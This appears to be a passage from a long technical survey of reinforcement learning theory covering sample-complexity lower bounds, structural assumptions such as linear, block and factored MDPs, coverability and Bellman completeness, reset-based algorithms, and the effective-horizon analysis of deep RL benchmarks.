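The MDPs that Chen and colleagues use to prove the lower limit show where the formula comes from. The states form S/2 pairs, each with a good state and a bad state, and each episode starts in the good state of a random pair. Every action there gives a reward of 1 but has about a 1/H chance of moving the agent to the bad state, which gives no reward and has no exit. At each step, one action is safer because its chance of causing that move is lower by ε/H². Always choosing the safer action gains roughly ε per episode, because it lowers the risk at H steps and each move to the bad state loses up to H in later rewards.

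For H = 20 and ε = 2, the learner has to distinguish a 4.5 per cent chance of dropping from a 5 per cent chance. That takes about 2,000 tries (H³/ε²) for each action in each pair. Multiplying this by the number of actions and the number of pairs gives the formula, apart from a constant factor. An MDP with 100 states and 10 actions would need about 2 million episodes.

Earlier guarantees were much weaker for short runs. The guarantee for UCB-VI matched the lower limit only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 80 billion for the same MDP. Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement. They also proved an instance-dependent bound showing that if the environment is nearly deterministic, total regret stays near SAH² however long the agent runs.

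When a problem's states and actions fit in a small table, a learner that must reach states by acting needs only slightly more trial and error in the worst case than one with a simulator that can start in any state.

### When every image is a new state

The same formula gives very little guidance when the states are images or texts. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. For fewer than about SAH episodes, the worst-case regret is proportional to the number of episodes, so the guarantee holds even for a learner that makes almost no progress. Pac-Man has about 10⁷⁰ states, so no learner will ever play that many episodes of it.

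Optimism can even do harm here. If one pixel of a robot's camera image changes, a table-based learner treats the new image as a state it has never visited. Its count for every action there is zero, so every action gets the maximum bonus, and the robot starts exploring because of that one pixel.

Text generation is more like the lock than a maze. The result of adding a token is known, so only the reward is unknown. If only one ten-token answer earns a reward, a learner that starts with no preference among 50,000 tokens needs about 5 × 10⁴⁶ attempts for an even chance of finding it.

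### Why one data set can't test every policy

Supervised learning also deals with images it has never seen before. To find a classifier within ε of the best in a finite class F, a learner needs a number of labelled examples proportional to

log |F| / ε²

where |F| is the number of classifiers. For 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers and ε = 0.1, this is about 7,000 examples, leaving out constants. The number of possible images doesn't appear.

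Chaudhry and Ren attribute this to the reuse of data. A learner can test every classifier in the class on the same labeled image. In reinforcement learning, an episode shows the results of the agent's actions, and may reveal nothing about a policy that would have chosen a different first action.

On the lock with two actions and 100 steps, each fixed sequence of actions is a policy, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies. The logarithm of that number is the same as for the classifiers, but the learner needs 6 × 10²⁹ episodes because each episode tests only one policy. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* uses this example, drawn as a binary tree with a reward at one leaf, to show how hard it is to learn a policy agnostically, which means matching the best policy in a given class without any assumption about the MDP.

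Chaudhry and Ren describe a method by Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng that collects episodes with random actions and reuses each one to evaluate every policy that would have acted the same way. It needs about Aᴴ log |F| / ε² episodes, where F is now the class of policies, and works even with infinitely many states. For a single step, this is the supervised bound multiplied by the number of actions. But with two actions and 20 steps, a given policy agrees with only about one in a million random episodes. The lock shows that no method can avoid the factor Aᴴ in general.

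Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the right answer, doesn't help. The class of all sequences already contains the optimal policy. Even a learner with a complete list of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible locks, one of which is the true MDP, would still have to try them.

### When the Q-function is a weighted sum

A more specific assumption might reduce the trial and error needed. Linear regression can find d unknown weights from a number of examples proportional to d. If Q∗ is a weighted sum of d known features, perhaps a learner can find its weights from about as few examples, however many states there are.

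The lock doesn't settle this question. At the last step, each possible lock has a Q∗ that is 1 for one complete sequence and 0 for all others. A set of features that could represent all these functions would need as many weights as there are sequences, so d would be exponential in H.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, found a harder example. They proved that any method that reliably comes close to the best return needs at least about

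min(e^(cd), 2ᴴ)

queries for some constant c above 0, up to a constant factor. The bound holds even if the learner knows the features and has a simulator that can start in any state.

Their construction relies on the fact that a d-dimensional space has at most d directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. It gives each action one of these nearly perpendicular directions as its main features. The weights of Q∗ point along the direction of one secret action, which is the best in every state. All the other actions are nearly at right angles to it, so their values are low and almost alike.

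The learner can find the secret action in two ways: by searching through exponentially many actions until it tries the right one, or by detecting small differences among the other actions from the rewards at the last step. Weisz and colleagues make those rewards random and the differences exponentially small. The gap between the secret action and the rest grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, until it is at least 1/4 at the first step. A learner that misses the secret action therefore does much worse, even though the evidence for it at the last step is very hard to detect.

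### A clear winner in every state

Requiring the best action to beat the second-best by a fixed amount in every state removes the tiny gaps at the last step that may cause the trouble. Under this requirement, a polynomial number of queries is enough for an agent with a simulator. But Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that an agent without a simulator still needs exponentially many episodes.

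In their MDP, each action leads either to a state named after that action or to a terminal state with no further reward. One secret action is again the best in every state, by at least 1/24. Except for rewards at the last step, the rewards and transitions of the other actions don't depend on which action is secret. The agent can therefore learn about the secret action only by taking it or by reaching the last step. It has at most an even chance of avoiding the terminal state at each step, so it reaches the last of 30 steps less than once in 500 million episodes.

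A simulator removes this obstacle because it can start at the last step. The reward there is exactly the weighted sum of the features, and about d well-chosen queries reveal all the weights. The benefit of a simulator thus depends heavily on what else the learner knows:

| What the learner can rely on | With a simulator | By acting from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A table of S states | About SAH³/ε² episodes' worth of data | About SAH³/ε² episodes |
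| Q∗ is linear in d features | Exponential | Exponential |
| Q∗ is linear, with a fixed gap | Polynomial | Exponential |

The two exponential bounds need an exponential number of actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves that with only about min(d^(1/4), √H) actions, there is still a lower bound exponential in that quantity, even with a simulator. If the number of actions is fixed, polynomial experience is enough in several cases, including when V∗ is linear, but the polynomial's exponent depends on the number of actions.

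Replacing a choice among 1,024 actions with ten yes-or-no choices doesn't generally get round this, because it creates intermediate states whose values the old features may not fit. The lower bound implies that no general method can build new features that do.

These bounds are easy to overestimate. If the constant in the exponent of the bound for few actions is 1, then 10,000 features and 100 steps give a bound of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand queries. The bound reaches 2¹⁰⁰ only with 100 million features and 10,000 steps. The proof by Wang and colleagues uses a formula that guarantees e^(d/288) nearly perpendicular directions for d features. For a thousand features, that is only 32, fewer than the thousand directions that are exactly perpendicular. For ten thousand features, it is about 10¹⁵.

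### Similar environments and fixed data

Researchers have tried many additional assumptions, and some restore efficient learning. In 2025 Karimi and Tan reviewed the results for linear Q∗ and described the exponential bound as robust to several variations, including one that assumes a minimum gap but no simulator.

Experience of similar problems doesn't always help either. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, considered a family of environments that have very similar rewards and transitions and share a starting state, from which one policy is nearly optimal in all of them. They proved that finding a policy that works across the family can take more than polynomial experience, even when the agent has a simulator for each environment and can solve each one efficiently on its own. They found an efficient method for environments with the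 same deterministic transitions when the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state.

In offline learning, the agent has a fixed set of data and can't try anything new. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a lower bound on the amount of data this can require even under three assumptions: the learner's class of functions contains Q∗, the data cover part of what the agent might do, and applying the Bellman equation to a function in the class gives another function in the class. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(εΔ²), where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best.

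The owner of the worn machine loses little by choosing wrongly when the two choices are worth almost the same. But in the 2026 construction, a learner that can't yet tell apart two actions with nearly equal values loses a large, fixed amount, however small Δ is.

### An instance for every algorithm

Each of these lower bounds shows that, for every algorithm, some MDP in the class is hard for it, and that MDP can differ from one algorithm to another. No single lock is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm that happens to start with the right sequence opens it at once.

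The proof also shows that no algorithm can open more than about half of all possible locks within Aᴴ/2 attempts, so hard settings are common among locks. None of the theorems here establishes how common locks are among the problems people want to solve. A program that learns a video game in a million episodes doesn't contradict these results, even if the worst case for games of that length is 10³⁰ episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead an agent has to search, because worst-case bounds were poor predictors of which benchmarks deep reinforcement learning could solve.

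The second step of the argument from generality therefore holds for experience as well as computation, but only for MDPs with very many states. Again, this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. The step is false for small tabular MDPs, because UCB-VI and its successors are efficient on every one of them.

Some evidence suggests that a related difficulty occurs in ordinary benchmarks. Chaudhry and Ren describe a theorem by Wang, Dean Foster and Kakade about estimating a policy's return from fixed data. Even if every policy's Q-function is linear in the features and the data cover all the features well, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. Errors at later steps feed into the estimates for earlier ones and can get larger each time.

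Wang and colleagues then looked for this effect in experiments, using features from neural networks trained to evaluate the policy they were studying. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, they began with a million samples from that policy and added data from random behaviour, which made the estimates substantially worse. In supervised learning one would expect good features and more data to help, so compounding errors seem to matter beyond the case constructed for the theorem. But the experiment tested evaluation from fixed data, and an agent that can act may correct such errors by collecting new data where its estimates are wrong.

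## Which assumptions about structure make learning provably feasible?

Theorists avoid the lower bounds of the previous section by restricting the class of MDPs. They typically assume that some quantity d, such as the number of features or hidden states, is small, and prove that the amount of experience needed for learning is polynomial in d, however many states there are.

### Transitions through a few channels

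In a linear MDP, each state and action comes with d known numbers φ₁, …, φ_d, its features. The reward is a weighted sum of them, and so is the chance of each next state:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′)

The learner doesn't know the weights μᵢ(s′). For example, suppose every order a dispatcher gives sends a lorry through one of five depots, and what happens next depends only on the depot. The dispatcher knows how likely each order is to lead to each depot, but not what happens after that. Then d is 5, however many situations the dispatcher might face.

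Under this assumption, the average value of the next state is a weighted sum of the same five features, whatever values V the states are given. Assuming only that Q∗ is a weighted sum is much weaker and leaves the exponential lower bounds in place. A learner can work backwards from the last step, fit each step's weights by linear regression, and add a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of features. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) proves that this method's regret after T steps is at most about √(d³H³T), regardless of the number of states and actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves this to about d√(H³K) over K episodes, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With five depots, 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, coming within 2 of the best return takes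 about 50,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A low-rank MDP has the same form, but the learner knows only a class of possible feature maps that includes the right one. The experience needed then also grows with the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of maps.

### Few hidden states behind many images

Suppose the owner of the machine that wears out sees only photographs of it. There are a huge number of possible photographs, but each one shows a machine that is either good or worn. This is an example of a block MDP, in which a small number S of hidden states determines the transitions and rewards, and each observation can come from only one hidden state. A correct decoder can therefore recover the hidden state from the observation, whereas in a general POMDP the same observation can come from several hidden states. The learner has a class Φ of possible decoders,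 such as neural networks of a given size, and assumes that one of them is correct.

The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of actions, the horizon, S and log |Φ|. The polynomial doesn't include the number of possible images. A correct decoder assigns two images that differ by one pixel to the same hidden state, so the robot no longer treats the second image as new.

### Parts that affect few other parts

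In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few others. Suppose a factory has fifty machines in a row, and the chance that a machine wears out depends on its own condition, the condition of the machine before it, and whether a worker repairs it. Each machine then has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 probabilities, so the whole factory has at most 400, even though it has 2⁵⁰ states. Michael Kearns and Daphne Koller showed in 1999 that if the learner knows which variables affect which, the experience it needs is polynomial in the number of these probabilities.

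Their method also requires a way to plan once the probabilities are known. A factored MDP is a compact description, so the hardness results for planning still apply.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Control engineers often assume that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise, and that costs are quadratic. Suppose a boat has to stay at a mark. Its next position is its current position x, measured from the mark, plus the engine's push u and random drift, and each step has cost x² + u². The policy with the lowest long-run average cost is to push back by about 0.618 times the distance from the mark, so a single number describes the best policy even though the boat has infinitely many possible positions.

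The captain has to estimate two numbers if they aren't known: how strongly position carries over from one step to the next, and how well the engine works. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that the best possible regret after T steps is about √(m²nT), where n is the number of state variables and m the number of controls. A simple method achieves this by estimating the dynamics, acting as if the estimates were right, and adding a little random variation to the controls. It has to start with a controller that already keeps the system stable. The linear model also usually holds only locally. For example, an engine has a maximum push, so the model fails when the boat is far from its mark.

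### How much is there to reach?

Coverability is a number that describes the environment without reference to features or decoders. For each state-action pair, there is a highest probability with which any policy can reach it at step h. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, taken at whichever of the H steps makes the sum largest. It is small when different policies mostly reach the same pairs.

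For the lock with two actions and 20 steps, each of the 2²⁰ complete sequences has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so coverability is about a million. For the photographed machine, it is at most 4. A policy can bring about each of the two hidden conditions with probability at most 1, and given a condition, the probabilities of its photographs add up to 1, so the photographs contribute at most 2. Allowing for two actions doubles this. By the same argument, a block MDP with S hidden states and A actions has coverability of at most SA. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) cites a bound of dA for a low-rank MDP with d features.

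Tengyang Xie and colleagues introduced coverability in 2022 and proved that low coverability makes efficient exploration possible if the learner's function class also satisfies a condition called Bellman completeness. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) states their result as regret that grows as √(CK) over K episodes, where C is the coverability.

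Coverability can be very large in a factored MDP. If the factory's workers let every machine wear out and then repair any set they choose at the same time, they can produce any of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of worn and repaired machines with near certainty. Coverability is then at least about 10¹⁵, although 400 probabilities describe the whole factory.

### Measures that unify the classes

Several researchers have looked for one property behind these separate assumptions. In 2017, Nan Jiang and colleagues proposed Bellman rank. When an agent follows a policy π up to step h and then takes the action that a candidate Q-function f recommends, the value f gives that action may differ from the reward plus the value f gives the next state. The average difference is f's average Bellman error under π. These errors form a table with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate. The Bellman rank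 is the rank of this table, the smallest M for which every entry is the dot product of a list of M numbers for the policy and a list of M numbers for the candidate.

In a block MDP, the rank is at most S, the number of hidden states. A policy affects the average error only through its probability of reaching each hidden state, so the policy's list contains those S probabilities. The candidate's list contains its average error in each hidden state.

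A low rank lets the learner rule out many candidates at once. The learner runs the policy of the candidate that predicts the highest return. If the policy earns that return, it is optimal, because Q∗ is still among the candidates and predicts no higher return. If it doesn't, the candidate has a large error at some step. The learner collects data at that step and discards every candidate with a large error on those data. Each failure tests a new direction in a space of M dimensions, so there are only about M failures per step, up to logarithmic factors.

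Bilinear classes, which Simon Du and colleagues introduced in 2021, relax this. The candidates can be models of the environment as well as Q-functions, and the product of two lists only has to bound the error, as long as the learner can estimate that product from data. Chaudhry and Ren present bilinear classes as unifying assumptions from separate earlier papers, none of which implies the others. The classes include linear MDPs, block MDPs, factored MDPs and the case where both V∗ and Q∗ are weighted sums of features. Kane and colleagues showed that this last case probably has no polynomial-time algorithm, so belonging to a bilinear class limits the experience a learner needs but not the computation.

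The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures whether a learner can always get information in return for the reward it gives up. Let M̂ be the learner's current estimate of the environment. For a price λ, the coefficient is

dec(λ) = min over p, max over M of { loss of p in M − λ × (difference between M and M̂ under p) }

Here p is a random choice of policy and M is any environment the learner considers possible. The loss is the shortfall from the best return in M, and the difference measures how easily the learner's observations would distinguish M from M̂. If the coefficient is small, the learner has a way of acting that either does well or reveals that its estimate is wrong. Regret over T episodes is then at most about

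T × dec(λ) + λ log (number of possible environments)

For A slot machines, dec(λ) is about A/λ. Choosing λ to balance the two terms gives regret proportional to √(AT), the usual rate. For a lock with N settings, suppose M̂ is a lock that never pays. A random attempt has only a 1/N chance of revealing anything, so dec(λ) stays above about 1/2 until λ reaches N/2, and the bound is useless for fewer than about N episodes.

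Foster and colleagues also proved lower bounds in terms of the decision-estimation coefficient, so it nearly characterises which classes of environments a learner can handle. It works best when the learner has a class of complete models. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) adapts it to learners that have only value functions. The adapted version covers bilinear classes and also Bellman-complete MDPs with low coverability.

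Wen Sun and colleagues proved in 2019 that on some factored MDPs, methods that use only value functions need exponentially many episodes, while a method that learns a model of the transitions needs only polynomially many.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Realizability requires the learner's class of functions to contain the right answer, here Q∗. Bellman completeness also requires the class to contain the backup of every function in it, meaning the function that results from putting the original into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Value iteration that starts with a function in the class then produces only functions in the class.

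Many algorithms need completeness because of a problem with noise called double sampling. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two final states, with rewards of 4 and 10, so its true value is 7. A natural way to test a candidate value function is to square the difference between its value for the action and its value for the state that followed. Q∗ is exactly right, but its error on this test is 9, since (7 − 4)² and (7 − 10)² are both 9. A function that values the action at 7 but the final states at 5.5 and 8.5 has an error of 2.25 on this test and another 2.25 for getting the rewards wrong. Its total error is 4.5, so the test ranks this incorrect function above Q∗.

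The usual remedy is to subtract from each candidate's score the score of the function in the class that best predicts the same targets. The best prediction for a target equally likely to be 4 or 10 is 7, so this removes the 9 from Q∗'s score and the first 2.25 from the rival's, leaving Q∗ with 0 and the rival with 2.25. But this works for every candidate only if the class contains the best predictor of each candidate's targets, which is what completeness requires.

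Gene Li's essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls completeness "a strange assumption". Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), points out that adding a single function to a complete class may make it incomplete. In the example of the machine that wears out, the class that contains only Q∗ is complete, because the backup of Q∗ is Q∗. Suppose we add the function that is zero everywhere. Its backup is the first round of value iteration, which gives 10 for running a good machine, 4 for running a worn one and −5 for repairing it. That backup isn't in the class, and if we add it, we also need its own backup, which at γ = 0.9 is 17.9, 7.6 and 4.0, and so on without end. Realizability still holds after every addition, because the class still contains Q∗.

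This fits badly with deep reinforcement learning, where researchers use very large networks partly to make it likely that the network can represent a good approximation of the answer. Making a network larger can break completeness, even though it can only help realizability. The class of all possible functions is complete, but it is so large that a guarantee that grows with the logarithm of the class's size is worthless. Theorems that allow small violations of completeness reduce the problem, though *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the resulting errors add up over the horizon.

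Linear MDPs don't have this weakness, because the backup of any function is a weighted sum of the features. Adding irrelevant features therefore does no harm beyond increasing d.

When a fixed data set covers only part of what the agent might do, completeness and a realizable Q∗ are enough to make learning feasible with linear function classes. The lower bound in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* shows that they are not enough for general function classes.

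### Are coverability and a realizable value function enough?

In the essay, Li asks whether a learner can do without completeness when the environment has coverability C and the learner's class of Q-functions contains Q∗. Is there an algorithm that learns by ordinary interaction in a number of episodes polynomial in C, the logarithm of the class size, the number of actions, the horizon and 1/ε?

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that there isn't. Their main reason is a 2022 proof by Foster and colleagues that a realizable Q∗ is insufficient for learning from fixed data, even if the data cover every policy well. That proof doesn't rule out that an online learner could do better by choosing what data to collect. Interaction does help in imitation learning, where the aim is to match an expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows that if the learner's class contains the expert's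 Q-function, learning is possible with interaction, while learning from fixed data requires extra coverage.

Average Bellman error, which Bellman rank uses, needs no correction in the double-sampling example, because the errors of Q∗ are 3 and −3 and average to zero. But a wrong candidate's errors can also cancel, and Xie and colleagues showed that methods that use average Bellman error can fail when coverability is the only structure available.

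Li explains why the conjecture would be difficult to prove. Under low coverability, a learner with a class of complete models can already learn efficiently, using experience that grows with the logarithm of the number of models. A hard example therefore needs a doubly exponential number of models, about 2^(2ᴴ), that share only about 2ᴴ Q-functions. With fewer models, the learner could use the model-based method, and with far fewer Q-functions, it could try their policies one by one. Li knows of no such example. The example would also have to become easy when the learner has resets, because Mhammedi and colleagues proved that a learner with resets can succeed.

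The question appears to have remained open through November 2026. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (May 2026) still assumes both coverability and completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (November 2026) reviews the known barriers and cites only results for fixed data.

Learning is harder when the learner has only a class of policies. Li reports that even with a simulator, such a learner can't achieve guarantees based on the coverability of the actual environment. The guarantees must instead depend on the class's spanning capacity, which is the highest coverability its policies could have in any environment with the same states and actions. In an example from *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, each policy in the class takes action 0 in all but one state, and the spanning capacity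 is only H + 1 for horizon H. If the simulator can start in any state, experience proportional to the spanning capacity is enough, apart from factors for the horizon, accuracy and size of the class. Without such a simulator, no polynomial bound holds in general, and it was still unknown in March 2026 whether a somewhat weaker bound does.

In Li's second open problem, such a learner can start episodes from a set of well-spread states, and its policy class contains the optimal policy. The standard methods also require the class to contain every policy they might produce while improving another one. Nobody knows whether any method can work without this requirement, and Li suspects that none can.

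### Returning to an earlier state

A program can save a simulator's memory and later resume from the same point. Mhammedi and colleagues study learners that can return to any state they have already visited. The simulators in the previous section allow more, because they can also start in states the learner has never visited.

Returning to a state removes the double-sampling problem, because the learner can repeat the same action there many times and compare the action's value with the average of the values that follow. With 100 repetitions in the example above, the score of Q∗ falls from 9 to 0.09. The rival scores about 2.27, because its error about the payments remains. The learner no longer needs its class to contain a function that predicts the targets.

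Their algorithm, SimGolf, needs only low coverability and a realizable Q∗. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, it comes within ε of the best return after about

H⁵C² log |𝒬| / ε⁴

episodes, where |𝒬| is the number of candidate Q-functions. This is polynomial but large. With H = 20, C = 40, ε = 2 and log |𝒬| = 100, it is 32 billion before constants and logarithms.

The theorem settles a problem in which most of what the agent sees is irrelevant. Suppose a robot's camera shows its arm and the traffic outside a window. The arm has a few hidden states, which the robot controls, while the traffic changes by itself and can have any number of states. Coverability stays low because no policy can influence the traffic, but Bellman completeness fails. Earlier methods worked only if the arm moved deterministically or each part of the image depended on one source. SimGolf requires neither, but the robot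 must be able to return to earlier states and the decoder class must contain the correct decoder.

Resets don't help with every difficulty. Weisz and colleagues proved their exponential lower bound for linear Q∗ even for learners with a stronger simulator. This is consistent with SimGolf's guarantee, which depends on coverability, because coverability is at least the number of actions and their construction has exponentially many actions.

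### Algorithms that also run quickly

SimGolf has to search the whole class for the most optimistic function that fits the data, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general. Mhammedi and colleagues offer a faster algorithm, RVFS, which combines search with a learned value function much as AlphaZero does, but it needs stronger assumptions. One distribution over next states must cover the outcomes of every action in every state. The learner must also be able to represent either the values of all near-optimal policies or, if the best action in every state is better than the others by a clear margin, the optimal value function and policy.

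Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, describe this trade-off as typical. Algorithms for block MDPs, or for classes with a low Bellman rank or a small decision-estimation coefficient, need few episodes but rely on subroutines for problems that may be computationally hard. Linear MDPs are an exception, but the learner must be given the features.

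A designer who doesn't know which features matter might include 10,000 of them, hoping the ten relevant ones are among them. The usual bound on the experience needed then grows with the full 10,000. Golowich and colleagues found an algorithm that needs an amount of experience polynomial in the number of relevant features, the logarithm of the total number of features (about 9 here), the number of actions, the horizon and 1/ε. Its running time is polynomial in the total number of features.

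The learner has to explore to find out which features matter, but it can explore efficiently only once it knows them. Earlier work assumed either that the learner is given a policy that explores well or that every policy explores well. Golowich and colleagues instead construct a small set of policies that together reach nearly every state about as often as any policy could. Their algorithm builds this set one step of the horizon at a time. To choose the policies, it estimates transitions from a limited number of representative states, just accurately enough to predict where further policies would lead. It finds these estimates by convex optimisation, which computers can do quickly.

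The same method learns block MDPs whose decoder is a shallow decision tree, in slightly more than polynomial time. For general decoders, known algorithms take time proportional to |Φ|, which for neural networks is exponential in the number of neurons. The 2024 paper *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* identifies special cases in which a good prediction algorithm is enough to make learning fast, including block MDPs with deterministic dynamics. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) also gives a fast algorithm by assuming that transitions are deterministic.

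| Assumption | Experience grows with | Is a fast algorithm known? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP, known features | Number of features | Yes |
| Sparse linear MDP | Relevant features, log of all features | Yes |
| Linear-quadratic control | State variables and controls | Yes |
| Factored MDP, known dependencies | Probabilities in the description | Only if planning is fast |
| Block MDP | Hidden states, log of number of decoders | For some kinds of decoder |
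| Low coverability and completeness | Coverability, log of number of functions | Not in general |

### Do real problems satisfy the assumptions?

Proving that low coverability makes learning feasible doesn't establish whether the problems of controlling warehouse robots or treating hospital patients have low coverability. The argument from generality would be weaker if theory could settle such questions without data. Theory can nearly do so for some assumptions. An engineer can derive approximately linear dynamics from physics, and a factory's designer knows which machines feed which others. But there is usually no such derivation for a robot with a camera or a program that writes text.

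Measuring the structure is difficult too. Coverability depends on the best chance any policy has of reaching each state. A researcher who tries a thousand policies and finds that they all reach the same states has established only a small lower bound on coverability, since an untried policy might reach new ones. Calculating the exact value requires a complete model, and if the MDP is a table small enough for that calculation, the researcher could solve it anyway. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes completeness as "rarely verifiable in advance" and recommends checking the Bellman errors that remain in practice.

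The existing measurements are few and indirect. Li cites the work on simulated robots by Wang and colleagues as evidence that completeness may not hold in practice. Their estimates got worse when they added random data, as one would expect if completeness failed, but they didn't measure completeness itself. In 2019 Justin Fu and colleagues ran Q-learning on problems small enough to solve exactly and found that larger networks made it more stable. Completeness may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests, or large networks may come close enough to satisfying it. Laidlaw and colleagues went further by calculating the effective horizon for whole benchmarks and comparing it with the performance of real algorithms.

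Supervised learning has the same gap. Golowich and colleagues (2024) observe that its success depends on properties of natural data that nobody can state precisely. Theory can still help find these properties by identifying quantities worth measuring.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, thinks that since planning is intractable in general, real agents probably manage by exploiting special properties of the world. Kosoy suggests two such properties. The first is that many processes consist of independent parts, so a person can choose next month's exercise routine and research goals more or less separately. The second is that planning separates into timescales. Someone arranging a trip to Paris has to choose a hotel, find the right page on a website and move a finger to the right key, but doesn't need to plan the walk to the airport escalator yet.

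Kosoy sketches a formal language that builds large environments from small MDPs in these two ways. In the second, a slow process depends only on how often the fast one visits each state and takes each action, not on the order of events. For a small MDP, linear inequalities describe the frequencies a policy can achieve, much as in the dual linear program for the worn machine. A planner can therefore find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description, even when a short description generates exponentially many states.

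This requires the rewards to separate along with the environment. For instance, the reward from two independent parts must be a weighted sum of the rewards from each. Kosoy leaves open how much experience a learner would need in such environments. Kosoy supports the two properties with everyday examples, like the trip to Paris, but doesn't measure how often real problems divide so cleanly.

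## Why does deep reinforcement learning succeed on some benchmarks and fail on others?

PPO and DQN, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, explore largely at random. In the worst case, random exploration needs exponentially many episodes, yet both algorithms learn many games within a few million steps. To find out what those games have in common, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote out 155 benchmark MDPs as complete tables. In most of those PPO solved, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would score highest if every later action were random.

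### Listing every state of a game

The BRIDGE dataset contains 67 MDPs from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small mazes with doors and keys). All are deterministic. To build each table, a program started from the game's first state and tried every action in every state it reached. The largest tables have tens of millions of states. One saved Atari state takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million would fill more than a terabyte. Laidlaw and colleagues compressed the data, merged states that looked and behaved the same, and dropped any game with more than 100 million states.

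To keep the tables manageable, they also cut every episode to between 10 and 200 steps. In most Atari games, each action lasted 30 frames, or half a second. Several games appear more than once with different episode lengths, so the 155 MDPs cover fewer than 155 games.

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of the table. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy network to favour actions that did better than expected, and limits how much the policy changes at each update. Each algorithm had five million steps per MDP and counted as successful only if it reached the best possible return. PPO succeeded on 95 MDPs and DQN on 117.

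### Acting greedily on the values of random play

The random policy picks every action with equal probability. Its Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action now and acting randomly ever after. One would expect these values to be a poor guide, since a good player doesn't act randomly later. But choosing the action with the highest random-policy value in every state was optimal in 104 of the 155 MDPs:

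| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| No | 15 | 36 | 51 |

PPO solved 77 per cent of the MDPs with this property and 29 per cent of those without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the property holds in every deterministic MDP whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. After any action in such an MDP, random play has some chance of reaching the goal if a route to it exists and no chance otherwise, so an action that gives random play any chance is optimal. All 33 MiniGrid mazes are of this kind. In the paper's listed results, the property also holds in 42 of the 55 Procgen MDPs but only 29 of the 67 Atari MDPs.

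The combination lock that rewards only one sequence also has the property, although it is the worst case for deterministic MDPs. Random play occasionally opens the lock after a correct first move and never after a wrong one, so the correct move has the higher value. But a learner needs a huge number of attempts to detect the difference. A useful measure of difficulty therefore has to include how many attempts it takes to estimate the values.

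### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues measure that cost with a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It has two settings, a number of lookahead steps k and a number of episodes m, and it builds a plan one action at a time:

1. For every possible sequence of k actions, run m episodes that replay the plan so far, take that sequence, and then act randomly to the end.
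2. Average the returns for each sequence.
3. Add the first action of the best sequence to the plan, and repeat from the next step.

With k = 1, this estimates the random policy's Q-function and acts greedily on it. A larger k helps when random play undervalues a good action. Suppose a safe road gives a reward of 3 and crossing a bridge gives 10, but an agent on the bridge must choose correctly between two moves, twice, or fall off and get nothing. Random play crosses the bridge a quarter of the time, so the agent estimates the bridge's value at 2.5 and takes the road. With k = 2, the agent also tries each first move on the bridge. The correct one is worth 5 on average, so the agent takes the bridge.

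For an MDP with horizon T and A actions, GORP uses T²Aᵏm steps: T choices, Aᵏ sequences for each choice, m episodes for each sequence and T steps in each episode. The effective horizon H combines k and m into one number:

H = minₖ (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The logarithm converts episodes into equivalent steps of lookahead. With four actions, for example, running 16 episodes per sequence instead of one takes as many episodes as looking two steps further ahead. GORP's sample complexity is then T²Aᴴ, while the worst-case bound is exponential in T.

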